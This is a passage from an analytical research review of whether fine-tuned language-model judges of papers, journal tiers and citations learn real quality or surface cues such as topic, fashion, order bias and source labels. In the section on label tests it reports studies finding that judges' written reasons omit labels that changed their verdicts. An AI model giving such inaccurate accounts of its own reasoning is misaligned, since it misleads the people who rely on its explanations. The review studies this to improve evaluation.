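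Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, found that models can be well calibrated while relying heavily on surface cues. They fine-tuned BERT and four similar models on eight classification tasks. They counted a verdict as a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among those most strongly associated with the label in the data. When the models sorted news stories by topic, between 92% and 97% of their verdicts were shortcuts, and every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. The paper's conclusion that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts goes too far, because in hate speech detection the share of shortcuts was about as high but the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. The definition also counts some good reasons as shortcuts, since a word like "President" is a sensible clue that a story is about world news.

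### Calibration after a shift

A judge that relies on a cue learns how reliable that cue was in the training data. If the cue becomes less reliable, the judge can't detect the change, so its confidence stays the same. The three judges at the invented journal are equally accurate on ordinary papers but perform differently on the set where topic and quality are unrelated.

| Judge | ECE, ordinary papers | Confidence gap, ordinary papers | Accuracy, topic and quality separated | ECE, topic and quality separated |
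|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads quality | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Reads topic | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Weighs both | 0 | 0.26 | 65% | 0.07 |

The judge that weighs both topic and quality is still 94% confident when the two agree, but it now gets only 80% of those papers right. Its confidence gap is still positive, at about 0.15, so a positive gap alone would be weak evidence even after a shift.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, developed this idea into a test for spurious correlations. In their example, a classifier gives certain patients a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. They proved that, for a simple class of linear models, a classifier calibrated in more than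 twice as many different environments as there are spurious features can't be using any of those features. Eight fields would therefore cover at most three spurious features. But language models aren't linear, and a text can contain far more than three cues.

Wald and colleagues require a model to be accurate as well as calibrated, because a model that always states the average success rate is calibrated but can't tell any cases apart. They also assume that the environment doesn't directly change the right answer. Journals break this assumption whenever they raise their standards, and then even a model that assesses a paper's quality perfectly will be miscalibrated.

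Gong and colleagues' calibration figures come from judges tested in the field they were trained on. A judge trained on older papers chose the top tier too often, which suggests that its probabilities had drifted. But this could just as easily have happened because standards had risen as because a cue had stopped predicting the tier.

The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of judges. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked models without special training to state the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks from mathematics to summarisation. They then used labelled answers from one task to correct the stated probabilities on another. With eight small open models, one common correction made the probabilities worse in 34% of 448 such transfers. This fell to 12% when they fitted the same correction to just 16 labelled answers from the new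 task. Each individual transfer result is noisy because there were only 40 answers per task.

Afrin and Shihab also show that calibration can't be inferred from accuracy. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%, and is perfectly calibrated. On a new task, the answers it rates at 25% are correct 75% of the time, and vice versa. On both tasks, half of the answers are correct, but the average calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases alone.

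Other studies suggest that how well confidence holds up on new data depends on how it is obtained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one version of its method had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that a simple formula for estimating confidence from a judge's activations carried over well to unseen benchmarks. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that prompted models were more overconfident on test sets containing shortcuts. None of these models learned from an institution's decisions, so although the studies show that calibration can break down after a shift, they don't show how often it would for a judge of journal tiers.

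### What confidence is good for in practice

Gong and colleagues propose using the models for triage, with confident verdicts accepted without review and uncertain ones sent to reviewers. This can work as long as new cases resemble the old ones, even if no one knows whether the verdicts depend on quality or on surface cues. Either way, an editor can use a model with 94.6% accuracy to predict where papers will end up.

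The benefit varies, though. In political science, Qwen3-4B was right on 58% of its most confident quarter, against 50.5% overall. It also isn't clear that people would do better on the cases where a model is uncertain. In management, Qwen3-30B-A3B was right on 42 of the 60 pitches in its more confident half and 28 (47%) of the other 60. The experts' majority vote matched the tier on 41.6% of the pitches where it produced a winner. Reviewers might recognise good ideas that the journals had ranked low, but the benchmark would count those judgements as mistakes.

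A more serious problem is that triage hides the errors a cue causes. At the invented journal, the judge that weighs both quality and topic would be 94% confident about 136 of the 200 ordinary papers, and right about 128 of them. In the other eight cases, it would reject four strong papers on payroll and accept four weak papers on remote work. All its confident verdicts on strong payroll papers and weak remote-work papers would be wrong. Nobody would catch these mistakes, because people review only the papers it is uncertain about.

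Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the same problem in real data. They trained image and language models on five datasets with known spurious correlations, and looked separately at the groups where the correlation didn't hold. Accepting only confident verdicts raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But it lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group in a dataset of celebrity photographs, where hair colour is correlated with gender. The model's confident verdicts on that group were wrong more often than its verdicts on the group as a whole. On a sentence-comparison task, accepting the more confident half of the verdicts raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

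### What a convincing confidence test would need

A better test would start from a suspected cue and look at cases where it predicts a different tier from the one recorded. In economics, these could be pitches for papers on specialist subjects that appeared in the leading general journals. A judge that relies on subject should be confidently wrong about many of them, while one that assesses quality should be right about more of them, or at least less confident in its errors. Researchers would have to finish calibrating the judge before seeing these cases, because recalibrating on them could hide the error they were looking for.

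They would also need to tell a broken cue from a change in standards. If journals had become more selective, the judge should be too generous across all subjects. Overconfidence concentrated in pitches with the suspected cue would point to the cue. That comparison needs recent labels from each group, and smaller effects need more labels. About 50 confident verdicts could distinguish 94% accuracy from 80%, but distinguishing 60% from 55% would take around 400.

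Finally, researchers should give the same test to a model trained only on topic categories. If it matched the full judge on familiar pitches, both in its confidence gap and in its accuracy on its most confident tenth, those results would give no reason to think the full judge had learned more than topic. If the full judge then stayed calibrated and was clearly more accurate where the topic-only model became overconfident, topic could no longer explain the full judge's confidence.

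## Whether the judgment holds for other years, fields and populations

Researchers have applied fine-tuned judges to papers from other years, fields and kinds of authors. A judge that stays accurate on these papers has learned something that doesn't depend on its exact training data. It could still have learned a surface cue, because journals keep their specialities for decades and topics often stay fashionable for years.

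### A shift has to break the cue

At the invented journal from the first section, topic points to the right verdict on 80% of papers. Suppose this share is $a$ in a new set of papers, while the journal's standard stays the same. The judge that reads quality still has an accuracy of 80%, and the judge that reads topic has an accuracy of $a$. The judge that weighs both is right 90% of the time when topic and quality agree and 40% of the time when they conflict, so its accuracy is $0.9a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.5a$.

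| Papers on which topic points the right way | Reads quality | Reads topic | Weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

If the share only falls to 70%, we could hardly tell the first judge from the third by testing them on 200 papers, since each score has a margin of error of about six points. So a transfer result means little unless we know how much the cue has weakened. None of the studies below reports how well topic alone predicts the verdicts in the new set.

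Falling accuracy is ambiguous too, because editors may have changed what they look for.

### A judge trained on older papers

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on management papers from 2015–2020 and tested it on their usual 120 pitches, all from articles published after June 2025. The model got 56 right (46.7%), compared with 70 (58.3%) for the version trained on recent papers. Its margin over guessing was about 65% of the recent version's. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for a pair of models whose probabilities were averaged, from 60.8% with recent training papers to 47.5% with the older ones.

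The older judge chose "exceptional" about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues think this is because journals have become more selective as submissions have grown, so that "the *signal* is durable but the *quality bar* drifts". If the judge gave about 45 such verdicts when only 30 pitches deserved them, at least 15 were wrong, which alone could account for a fall of 14 correct answers. Li provides some outside support for a rising bar, finding that the execution of papers in the five leading economics journals improved by about 0.037 standard deviations a year between 2010 and 2015.

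However, the two versions differ in more than the age of their training data. The older one had 3,368 training pairs and the recent one 4,479. A different mix of tiers in the older data could also have made that version's ratings too high, because training moves a model's probabilities towards the tier frequencies in its training data.

Even if age explains the whole drop, this shift leaves each journal's subject matter in place as an important cue. *Strategic Management Journal*, for example, published research on strategy in 2015 and still does. A judge that recognised the subjects of particular journals would therefore keep much of its accuracy and lose some as new topics appeared. A judge of quality would also lose some accuracy as standards rose. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a judge without retraining it every year, but it does little to show what the judge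 has learned.

### Management judges in seven other fields

Changing the field makes more cues useless, because most of management's topics and journals are irrelevant in political science or psychology. Gong and colleagues gave the four management judges the test pitches from the other seven fields without further training. The last column below shows the same models' average scores on those pitches before fine-tuning.

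| Management judge | Management | Mean of seven other fields | Before fine-tuning, same seven fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 37.9% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.3% | 33.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57.5% | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2% | 32.4% | 25.0% |

Three of the four fine-tuned judges did about as well as frontier models given only instructions, which average about 32% across the eight fields. In economics, even the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (43.5%) did slightly worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without fine-tuning (44.5%).

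Some of the improvement carried over to other fields. The three smaller fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions by six or seven points, about a fifth of their gain in management. With 1,400 pitches per model, this is unlikely to be chance. But part of the gain may only reflect better use of the labels. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored exactly 25.0% in five of the seven fields. A model that puts every pitch in the same tier gets that score, even if it can tell strong pitches from weak ones.

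Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain what carried over. Public administration is arguably the closest of the seven fields to management, yet all four judges had their lowest or nearly lowest scores there, and two scored exactly 25%. Judges trained on a field's own papers also do worst in public administration, so its tiers may be hard to predict. A genre cue seems more plausible. Management's top tier includes a journal that publishes only theory, and psychology's top tier consists mostly of reviews and theory, so a judge that had learned to reward pitches without data would do better in psychology. GPT-4.1 scored 43.5% there, while the smaller judges scored 30% to 32.5% and evidently gained much less.

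All four judges also chose "strong" too often and "limited" too rarely in all seven fields. A judge can rank pitches well and still put them in the wrong tiers, so exact accuracy may understate how much of the judgment transferred. Gong and colleagues released all 5,600 predictions, so anyone could check the rankings.

Most of what the models learned applies only to the journals they were trained on. This weak transfer counts against a more ambitious reading of "scientific taste", in which models learn what makes a research idea good in general. But they may still have learned to judge management research. If a field's standard is tacit knowledge that belongs to its community, as Gong and colleagues argue, we shouldn't expect it to work elsewhere.

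### Judges trained on citations

Transfer looks much better in a study that trained models on citations, which record what a community of researchers used rather than what an institution accepted. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers has more citations. The model read the titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and chose one paper, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct choices. The training set had 720,341 pairs of preprints from 2024 or earlier, with both papers in a pair from the same subfield and a similar date.

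Written reasoning caused no obvious trouble here, although it did badly in the management study. The contrast suggests that it did badly there because the study had under 5,000 training pairs and four possible answers, rather than because good judgment can't be put into words.

The table gives accuracy before and after training. In the second and third rows, the trained models had seen only computer science papers.

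| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar years and fields (1,000 pairs) | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Trained on computer science, tested on mathematics | 71.1% → 77.9% | 79.9% → 83.3% |
| Trained on computer science, tested on physics | 51.8% → 60.6% | 64.4% → 70.9% |
| Papers from 2025 (904 pairs) | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Biology preprints (160 pairs) | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |
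| ICLR review scores (611 pairs) | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention scores (599 pairs) | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

Both models scored above 80% on papers from 2025, which appeared after the base models' release, so they can't have been recalling those papers' reputations. But the citation counts date from July 2026, at most about a year and a half after publication. Early citations depend heavily on how fashionable a topic is, and topics that were fashionable in 2024 probably still were in 2025. So, as with the management journals, testing on later papers does little to separate judgment from recognising fashionable topics.

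The change of field is a harder test. In mathematics and physics, the models trained on computer science gained between a third and three fifths as much as those trained on all fields. They may have carried over a preference for surveys and widely usable tools, which tend to collect citations in most fields. That preference would be sensible for judging citations, since people cite papers partly because they are useful. In biology, the models got only five and nine more pairs right out of 160, and the smaller model's gain could easily be chance.

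Reviewers for the ICLR conference rated papers before most of the citations existed. A model that had learned only what attracts citations shouldn't do well on their scores, but the larger model got 88.5% of the pairs right. These pairs are unusually easy, though, because Tong and colleagues dropped the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by rating. The median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A badly written abstract might be enough to identify many of the weaker papers. Many ICLR submissions are also on the preprint server that supplied the training data, and the description of this test set mentions no step to exclude papers used in training.

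The models that weren't fine-tuned were also stronger here than in the study of journal tiers. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored 81.6% on the familiar test, about a percentage point below the best fine-tuned judge, and it did better than that judge in computer science. So a general model can predict citations quite well without fine-tuning.

### How the scoring affects the gains

Language models often prefer whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. A model that always picks the first paper scores 0%, one that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that consistently follows an arbitrary rule, such as preferring the longer title, scores about 50%.

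A model's score can therefore rise a lot without the model learning anything about papers. Suppose it identifies the right paper in 40% of the pairs and picks the first paper in the rest, and so scores 40%. If training only replaces picking the first paper with an arbitrary but consistent rule, the score rises to 70%.

Order bias matters most for the small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 5.3% to 61.9%, and as many as 47 of those 57 points could have come from losing that bias. On the ICLR pairs it went from 1.6% to 73.7%. The larger models could in principle have the same problem. If all of Qwen3-4B's initial errors came from choosing by position, a consistent rule alone would have raised it from 58.1% to about 79%, more than the 77.3% it reached. That extreme is unlikely, but accuracy averaged over the two orders would measure the gain more fairly, because a model that always picks the first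 paper would start at 50%.

The final scores don't have this problem. A judge that ignored the content wouldn't be expected to score much above 50%, so the score of 83% shows that the larger model uses something in the text.

### Pairs matched by author or topic

Tong and colleagues then tried to remove specific cues by matching the papers in each pair. In one test, the papers in each of 541 pairs were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. In another, the papers in each of 245 pairs came from the same year and subfield and had similar topics, measured by comparing numerical representations of their titles and abstracts. Training improved both Qwen3 models on both tests, by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

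A judge that had learned only to recognise famous researchers' work should have gained little on the first test, and one that only sorted papers by broad topic should have gained little on the second. The gains on both tests are some of the best evidence against simple versions of the cue explanation. Qwen3-4B's larger gain on ordinary pairs, 19.2 points, suggests that such cues still contributed something. But closely matched papers are harder for any judge to tell apart, so the difference doesn't measure how much the cues contributed.

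The matching is also incomplete, because papers linked to the same person can have different co-authors, and papers with similar abstracts can use more or less fashionable methods. The loss of order bias could account for part of these gains as well.

Popularity is also hard to classify as a surface cue in this study. In a published example, the judge's written reasoning discusses the topic's relevance, "Citation Momentum" and how quickly the area is changing, which are all reasonable things to consider when predicting which paper has more citations. A judge could pass all of these tests by learning to predict popularity, which is the standard in its training data, without learning which ideas are good.

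### Economics working papers from 2010–2015

The judge was trained on published articles. Li applied it to a different population, 6,208 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States issued between 2010 and 2015. Li reports that the judge rated 53.3% of the papers that later reached the five leading journals "exceptional". An author or editor would more often want to know how likely a paper with that rating is to reach those journals. The numbers in the last column are calculated from Li's percentages.

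| Where the paper ended up | Papers | Share rated "exceptional" | Number rated "exceptional" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading journals | 836 | 53.3% | 446 |
| Leading specialist journals | 1,622 | 28.8% | 467 |
| Middle tier | 1,006 | 19.9% | 200 |
| Lower tier | 804 | 15.7% | 126 |
| No listed journal | 1,940 | 23.6% | 458 |

Of about 1,697 papers with the top rating, 446 (26%) appeared in the five leading journals, roughly twice the base rate of 13.5%. A slightly larger number appeared in no listed journal.

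The top rating was about 2.3 times as common among papers that reached the five journals as among the rest. On the balanced economics test of Gong and colleagues, the best judge's ratio was 5.3. The difference in population may explain part of the drop. Few authors in this elite series write for actuarial or agricultural journals, so the judge can't rely on such easy contrasts in subject. We would expect its ratio to fall if subject had given it much of its accuracy on the benchmark. But the working papers probably also vary less in quality, which would make any judge's task harder.

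Two of Li's results are hard to explain by surface cues. The score is still associated with placement in a regression that compares papers within the same subfield and year. With execution, connections and the author's record held fixed, a paper one standard deviation higher on the score was about seven percentage points more likely to reach a leading general or specialist journal. Broad subject can't explain that, although finer differences in topic might.

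The other result compares papers by the same author. Among 4,119 papers by 1,174 authors with at least two papers each, the coefficient on the score was 0.183, compared with 0.270 when papers by different authors were pooled. So about two thirds of the association remains when the author stays the same. A judge that detected only the style of successful economists couldn't produce this remaining association, but one that detected fashionable topics could, because the same economist may write about both fashionable and obscure questions.

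### Circularity and hindsight

Li distinguishes two ways the judge's training could contaminate these results. The first is *leakage*, where scored papers were also in the training data. Only 42 were, and removing them lowers the score's coefficient by 3.6%. The second, *circularity*, is more serious, because the judge learned to predict journal tiers and Li then uses its score to explain journal placement. A strong relation between score and placement confirms that the judge does what it was trained to do, even if none of the scored papers were in the training data.

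To deal with this, Li repeats parts of the analysis with ratings from a general-purpose model that had no training on journal outcomes. Its ratings correlated at 0.44 with the judge's scores, so the two share something that didn't come from the journal labels. The general-purpose model's ratings accounted for slightly more of the explained variation in which papers reached the five leading journals than the judge's scores did (13.9% against 13.1%). The trained judge's advantage was in the lower tiers. This fits the economics benchmark, where the judge separated the lower tiers well but often confused the top two.

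Citations provide a weak check on the score that doesn't come from the journal tiers themselves. Among papers in the same tier, those scoring one standard deviation higher had only about 5% more citations. The untrained ratings didn't show this relation. So the score contains a little information about a paper's influence beyond the tier the model was trained to predict.

The leakage check doesn't rule out hindsight. The judge was fine-tuned on the most recent five years of publications, but Li applies it to older papers. The lines of research that succeeded around 2012 shaped what the leading journals published a decade later, so a judge trained on the later papers could have learned which of the earlier questions turned out to matter. The underlying language models' pre-training data may also have included these older papers, or discussions of them, and a distinctive research question can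 identify a paper without its authors' names. The same applies to the general-purpose model, which Li treats as free of contamination. An editor in 2012 had no such hindsight, so these results probably overstate how well the judge would do on new working papers.

### Papers written by AI

*The Ideation Bottleneck* applies the judges to AI-generated research, which was absent from their training data. Li compared 41 published papers by people with 912 economics papers from the University of Zurich's APE project, in which language models carry out the whole research process. Another language model turned each paper's abstract and introduction into a pitch, and two fine-tuned judges rated the pitches.

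The judge based on GPT-4.1-nano rated 30 of the 41 human papers (73.2%) and 22.9% of the AI papers "exceptional". Only nine of the human papers came from a journal in that tier, *American Economic Review*. The other 32 came from *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, which the economics ranking puts in the strong tier. So at least 21 of the 30 top ratings went to papers from the lower-tier journal, and the judge assigned the correct tier to at most 20 of the 41. The second judge, Econ-30B, gave the human papers an average 33.8% chance of being exceptional, compared with 60.5% from the first judge.

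Both judges rate the human papers as better, by a gap far too large for chance to explain. One possible explanation is the difference in method. About 74% of the AI papers use difference-in-differences, a standard design that compares changes over time in places with and without a new policy, compared with only 24% of the human papers. The pitches state the method, so a judge could favour the human papers simply by marking this design down.

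To see how much of the gap between human and AI papers method could explain, suppose a judge's average probability that a paper is exceptional depends only on whether the paper uses difference-in-differences, not on who wrote it. Econ-30B gave the AI papers an average of 2.1%. Since 26% of them use other methods, the average for other methods could be at most $0.021/0.26 \approx 8\%$. The human papers, 76% of which use other methods, would then average at most $0.76 \times 8\% \approx 6\%$, far below the actual 33.8%. Method alone therefore explains very little of Econ-30B's gap. It could explain all of the GPT-4.1-nano judge's gap, but only if that judge's average was about 75% for other designs and about 15% for difference-in-differences.

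Style is harder to rule out as an influence on the scores, because the judges were trained on pitches of published articles and an AI system's habits of framing a question may survive in the summary. A policy evaluation that applies a standard method to a new case may also be a modest idea by the standards of economics journals, in which case a lower score would be correct. Li suggests that reliance on one method may itself limit the research questions an AI system can generate.

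Selection could also be a simpler explanation for much of the gap between the human and AI papers. Editors had selected the 41 human papers and referees had helped to improve them, while the AI papers were the unselected output of a project. In Li's other study, judges rated 23.6% of the human working papers that reached no listed journal "exceptional", about the same as the 22.9% for AI papers here, though the two figures come from somewhat different procedures.

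It isn't clear what the judges were trained on. The paper's limitations section says both were trained mainly on management and organisational behaviour decisions, but *Merit or networks?* describes the same pair as about 70% accurate in economics. If the limitations section is right, the weak transfer between fields applies here too, since the management versions of these models got only 37% and 38% of economics pitches right.

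### Building a shift that separates the explanations

No single cue easily explains all of these results. A model that had learned each journal's usual subject could still judge well in later years, but this can't explain why higher-scoring papers place better within the same economics subfield. Fashion could explain that and most of the citation results, but it should help less when two papers have similar topics. But a model can combine several cues, and none of these studies removed more than one or two at a time.

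The matching used for citations would also work well for journal tiers. Researchers could pair pitches of the same genre on nearly the same subject, one from a leading journal and one from a lower tier, and ask the judge which came from the better journal. They should first train a model on topic and genre alone and confirm that it does little better than guessing on these pairs. About 200 pairs would usually be enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing, while 55% would require about 800.

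The papers should be newer than the judge's underlying model, so that their outcomes can't be in its training data. In a comparison across years, both versions of the judge need the same number of training pairs and the same mix of tiers. The comparison should measure how well each version ranks the pitches as well as how often it names the exact tier. Together, these measures would show whether a version had become worse at distinguishing better ideas from weaker ones or only at placing the boundaries between tiers.

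A study of AI-written papers needs a fairer human comparison group, such as unpublished working papers from the same year on similar policy questions. Researchers could have the same language model rewrite the introductions of both groups before extracting the pitches, to reduce differences in style. They would also need blind ratings from economists, because most of the AI papers have no journal decisions to check the judge against.

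## Whether controlled edits and internal probes can find the judgment

Even closely matched papers differ in unmeasured ways, so a controlled edit compares a pitch with an altered copy of itself. A judge that relies on quality should lower its rating when researchers damage the substance but keep the topic, wording and length nearly the same, and should keep its rating when they change only the surface. Internal probes use unedited text and search the model's activations for something that tracks quality.

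### Editing one pitch in two ways

The pitch about gaming skills on résumés is for an experiment to test whether listing gaming hurts an applicant compared with listing a team sport, volleyball. Suppose an editor changes only the sentence describing the design, replacing the two activities with console gaming and computer gaming. The topic, vocabulary and length hardly change, but the experiment can't answer its question because it no longer includes a team sport. For comparison, the editor also writes a paraphrase that changes the original sentence about as much but keeps volleyball.

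A judge might think less of the broken design without moving it to a lower tier. An average over the tier probabilities would register this:

$$Q(x) = 4P(\text{exceptional}\mid x) + 3P(\text{strong}\mid x) + 2P(\text{fair}\mid x) + P(\text{limited}\mid x).$$

The judge's response to the flaw is the fall in $Q$ from the original to the broken version, and its response to the paraphrase is the fall from the original to the paraphrase. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the original and leaves a simple contrast:

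$$C = Q(x_{\text{paraphrase}}) - Q(x_{\text{broken}}).$$

Three invented judges show how it works.

| Version of the pitch | Reads substance | Reads topic | Marks down any edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Paraphrase | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Broken design | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Contrast $C$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without the paraphrase, the last judge would look almost as perceptive as the first. But a difference of zero between the two responses doesn't distinguish the last two judges, so researchers should report both responses as well as the difference.

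Another edit can target a suspected cue, such as topic. The same experiment could test whether investors mark down start-up founders who list gaming. This keeps the logic of the design but moves the topic from personnel selection to entrepreneurship, which different journals cover. If the rating rises, topic affects the verdict, but it is a surface cue only if editors would consider the two versions equally good.

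### Judges that miss overstated claims

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of this test on scientific claims. Some edits widened a claim, for example by turning "some" into "all", and others made it firmer, such as by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, register or word order. Three annotators, who didn't know which version was the original, decided whether each edit made the claim go further beyond its evidence. Using human annotators matters because a model that set the right answers might make the same mistakes as the judges.

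Seven models graded the claims, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a cutoff for each model that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after control edits. On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of control edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive model, with its verdict changing after 56.1% of the overstating edits, and Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive, at 9.3%. Edits that widened a claim changed the verdict more often than edits that made it firmer (38.3% against 26.2%), and deleting a hedge changed it in only 21.0% of cases.

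The verdict changed after 31.9% of the overstatements and 5.5% of the control edits, a difference of 26.4 points. Chen and colleagues argue against reducing the results to a single number. A judge that changed its verdict after 94.5% of the overstatements and 68.1% of the control edits would have the same difference, but it would change its verdict too often rather than too rarely. The difference does expose the extremes, since it is zero both for a judge that never changes its verdict and for one that always does.

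The low response rate may partly reflect the grading scale. A judge that lowers its grade slightly counts as missing the edit unless the grade crosses the cutoff. One of the seven judges used so few distinct grades that it had only two usable settings. An average like $Q$ would pick up smaller responses.

### Labels that change the verdict

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) left the text alone and changed only what the judge was told about it. The study gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. It labelled each text with an invented source or date, then swapped the labels within each pair. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The labels must therefore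 have changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. The shift for Gemini was 16 points. Both models also preferred text labelled as human to text labelled as machine-written, and neither mentioned the labels in its written reasons.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On the stories, date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and education labels shifted Qwen3-235B's by 74. Gender labels shifted no model's choices by more than six points, and with 100 pairs a shift that small could be chance.

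Some models mentioned the labels in their reasons. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and the date labels shifted its choices by 32 points. It mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only three points. A written reason can therefore omit a factor that affected the verdict or include one that barely did.

Some of these labels are relevant. An explanation of a scientific question is more likely to be right if it was written by an expert, or in 2025 rather than 1950. The preference for recent short stories is harder to defend.

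The judges in these three studies were given only instructions and weren't trained on an institution's decisions, so their error rates don't show how often a model fine-tuned to judge journal tiers would miss a flaw. Fine-tuning might make a model more sensitive to the faults that editors penalise, or it might teach the model a new cue, as it did when Xu and Gao trained judges on agent logs. As in these studies, a fine-tuned judge could be very stable under paraphrase and still miss most changes of substance, and reading its written reasons can't replace testing for this.

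*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) shows that training can change how a judge responds to even a very crude edit. The study followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and asked each version to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which was more creative, both raw models reliably preferred the intact story. Every trained version failed this check, and one chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. But all the trained versions passed when asked which was better. An edit test should therefore use the same instructions the judge will have in practice.

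### The closest tests on peer review, courts and grants

No published study appears to have run both halves of the edit test, or an internal probe, on a model fine-tuned on journal, court or grant decisions. Gong and colleagues report no controlled edits and didn't examine their models' activations.

The closest evidence concerns systems that write peer reviews. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and used a language model to introduce 391 flaws, such as presenting a correlation as a cause or weakening a result without changing the conclusion that rested on it. Another 540 edits changed only things like spelling, layout or whether a sentence was active or passive. Two of the automatic reviewers, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, had been fine-tuned on peer-review data.

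None of the reviewers responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits, whether in its score, its tone or the number of comments about soundness. To rank them, Dycke and Gurevych divided the difference between the two average responses by the spread of responses to harmless edits:

$$z = \frac{|\text{mean response to flaws} - \text{mean response to harmless edits}|}{\text{standard deviation of responses to harmless edits}}.$$

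The average $z$ over the three measures was 0.126 for Reviewer2 and 0.042 for DeepReviewer. An artificial reviewer built to mention every flaw and lower its score reached 1.702, so the test could have detected a competent reviewer.

This result shows that training on peer reviews doesn't guarantee that a model will attend to a paper's logic. But these systems learned to write reviews rather than predict decisions, and a single flaw is easier to overlook in a full paper than in a 150-word pitch. The reviews also varied a lot after harmless edits, which could hide a small response to the flaws. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

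*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) used rewritten paragraphs to test two released models that predict whether a paper will be accepted. It found that how well two predictors agree on the ranking of papers doesn't show how well they agree on the effect of an edit. So Gong and colleagues' models, which gave similar verdicts, might still respond quite differently to a flaw in the same pitch.

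For grants, *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) planted 42 flaws in six proposals, each meant to damage only one of six aspects of quality, and checked whether model-written reviews criticised them. In law, *PROSE* (2026) turned the facts of a guilty case into those of an innocent one by changing a single element of the offence, without adding people, places or crimes. Such edits suit court cases because legal doctrine specifies which facts should change the verdict. Journals have no equivalent doctrine, so editors need to confirm that an edit to a pitch matters.

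### Edits that change too much, and experts who disagree

An edit that looks harmless can still change what a sentence claims. The model that wrote the control edits for Chen and colleagues padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence never stated. Of the 46 padded sentences in the first batch, 67.4% had changed the claim, according to a majority of annotators. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases lowered the figure to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed about whether adding descriptive detail changes a claim, so the researchers excluded both kinds of edit that made sentences longer.

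Human checks and harmless control edits can limit this problem, and the remaining errors are often too few to explain a result. In the study by Dycke and Gurevych, annotators judged that 90.2% of the planted flaws damaged the paper's soundness. Even if the others did no damage, a perfect reviewer would still have responded to about nine flaws in ten. The annotators considered only 79.4% of the edits minimal, but extra changes would be more likely to produce a false response than to hide a real one.

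Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. The management editors in Gong and colleagues' study hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged in. Comparing two versions of the same pitch should be easier, because an editor doesn't have to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. Chen and colleagues' annotators gave the same answer 85.2% of the time when they compared two versions of a claim. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators, who assessed whether edits to a full paper had made it unsound, agreed much less.

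Researchers could keep only the edits that editors agree on, but those will tend to be the obvious ones. A model that can detect a missing comparison group may still be unable to identify which of several sound ideas is more interesting. The method is therefore better for showing that a model lacks judgment than for showing that it has the subtle kind that Gong and colleagues call taste.

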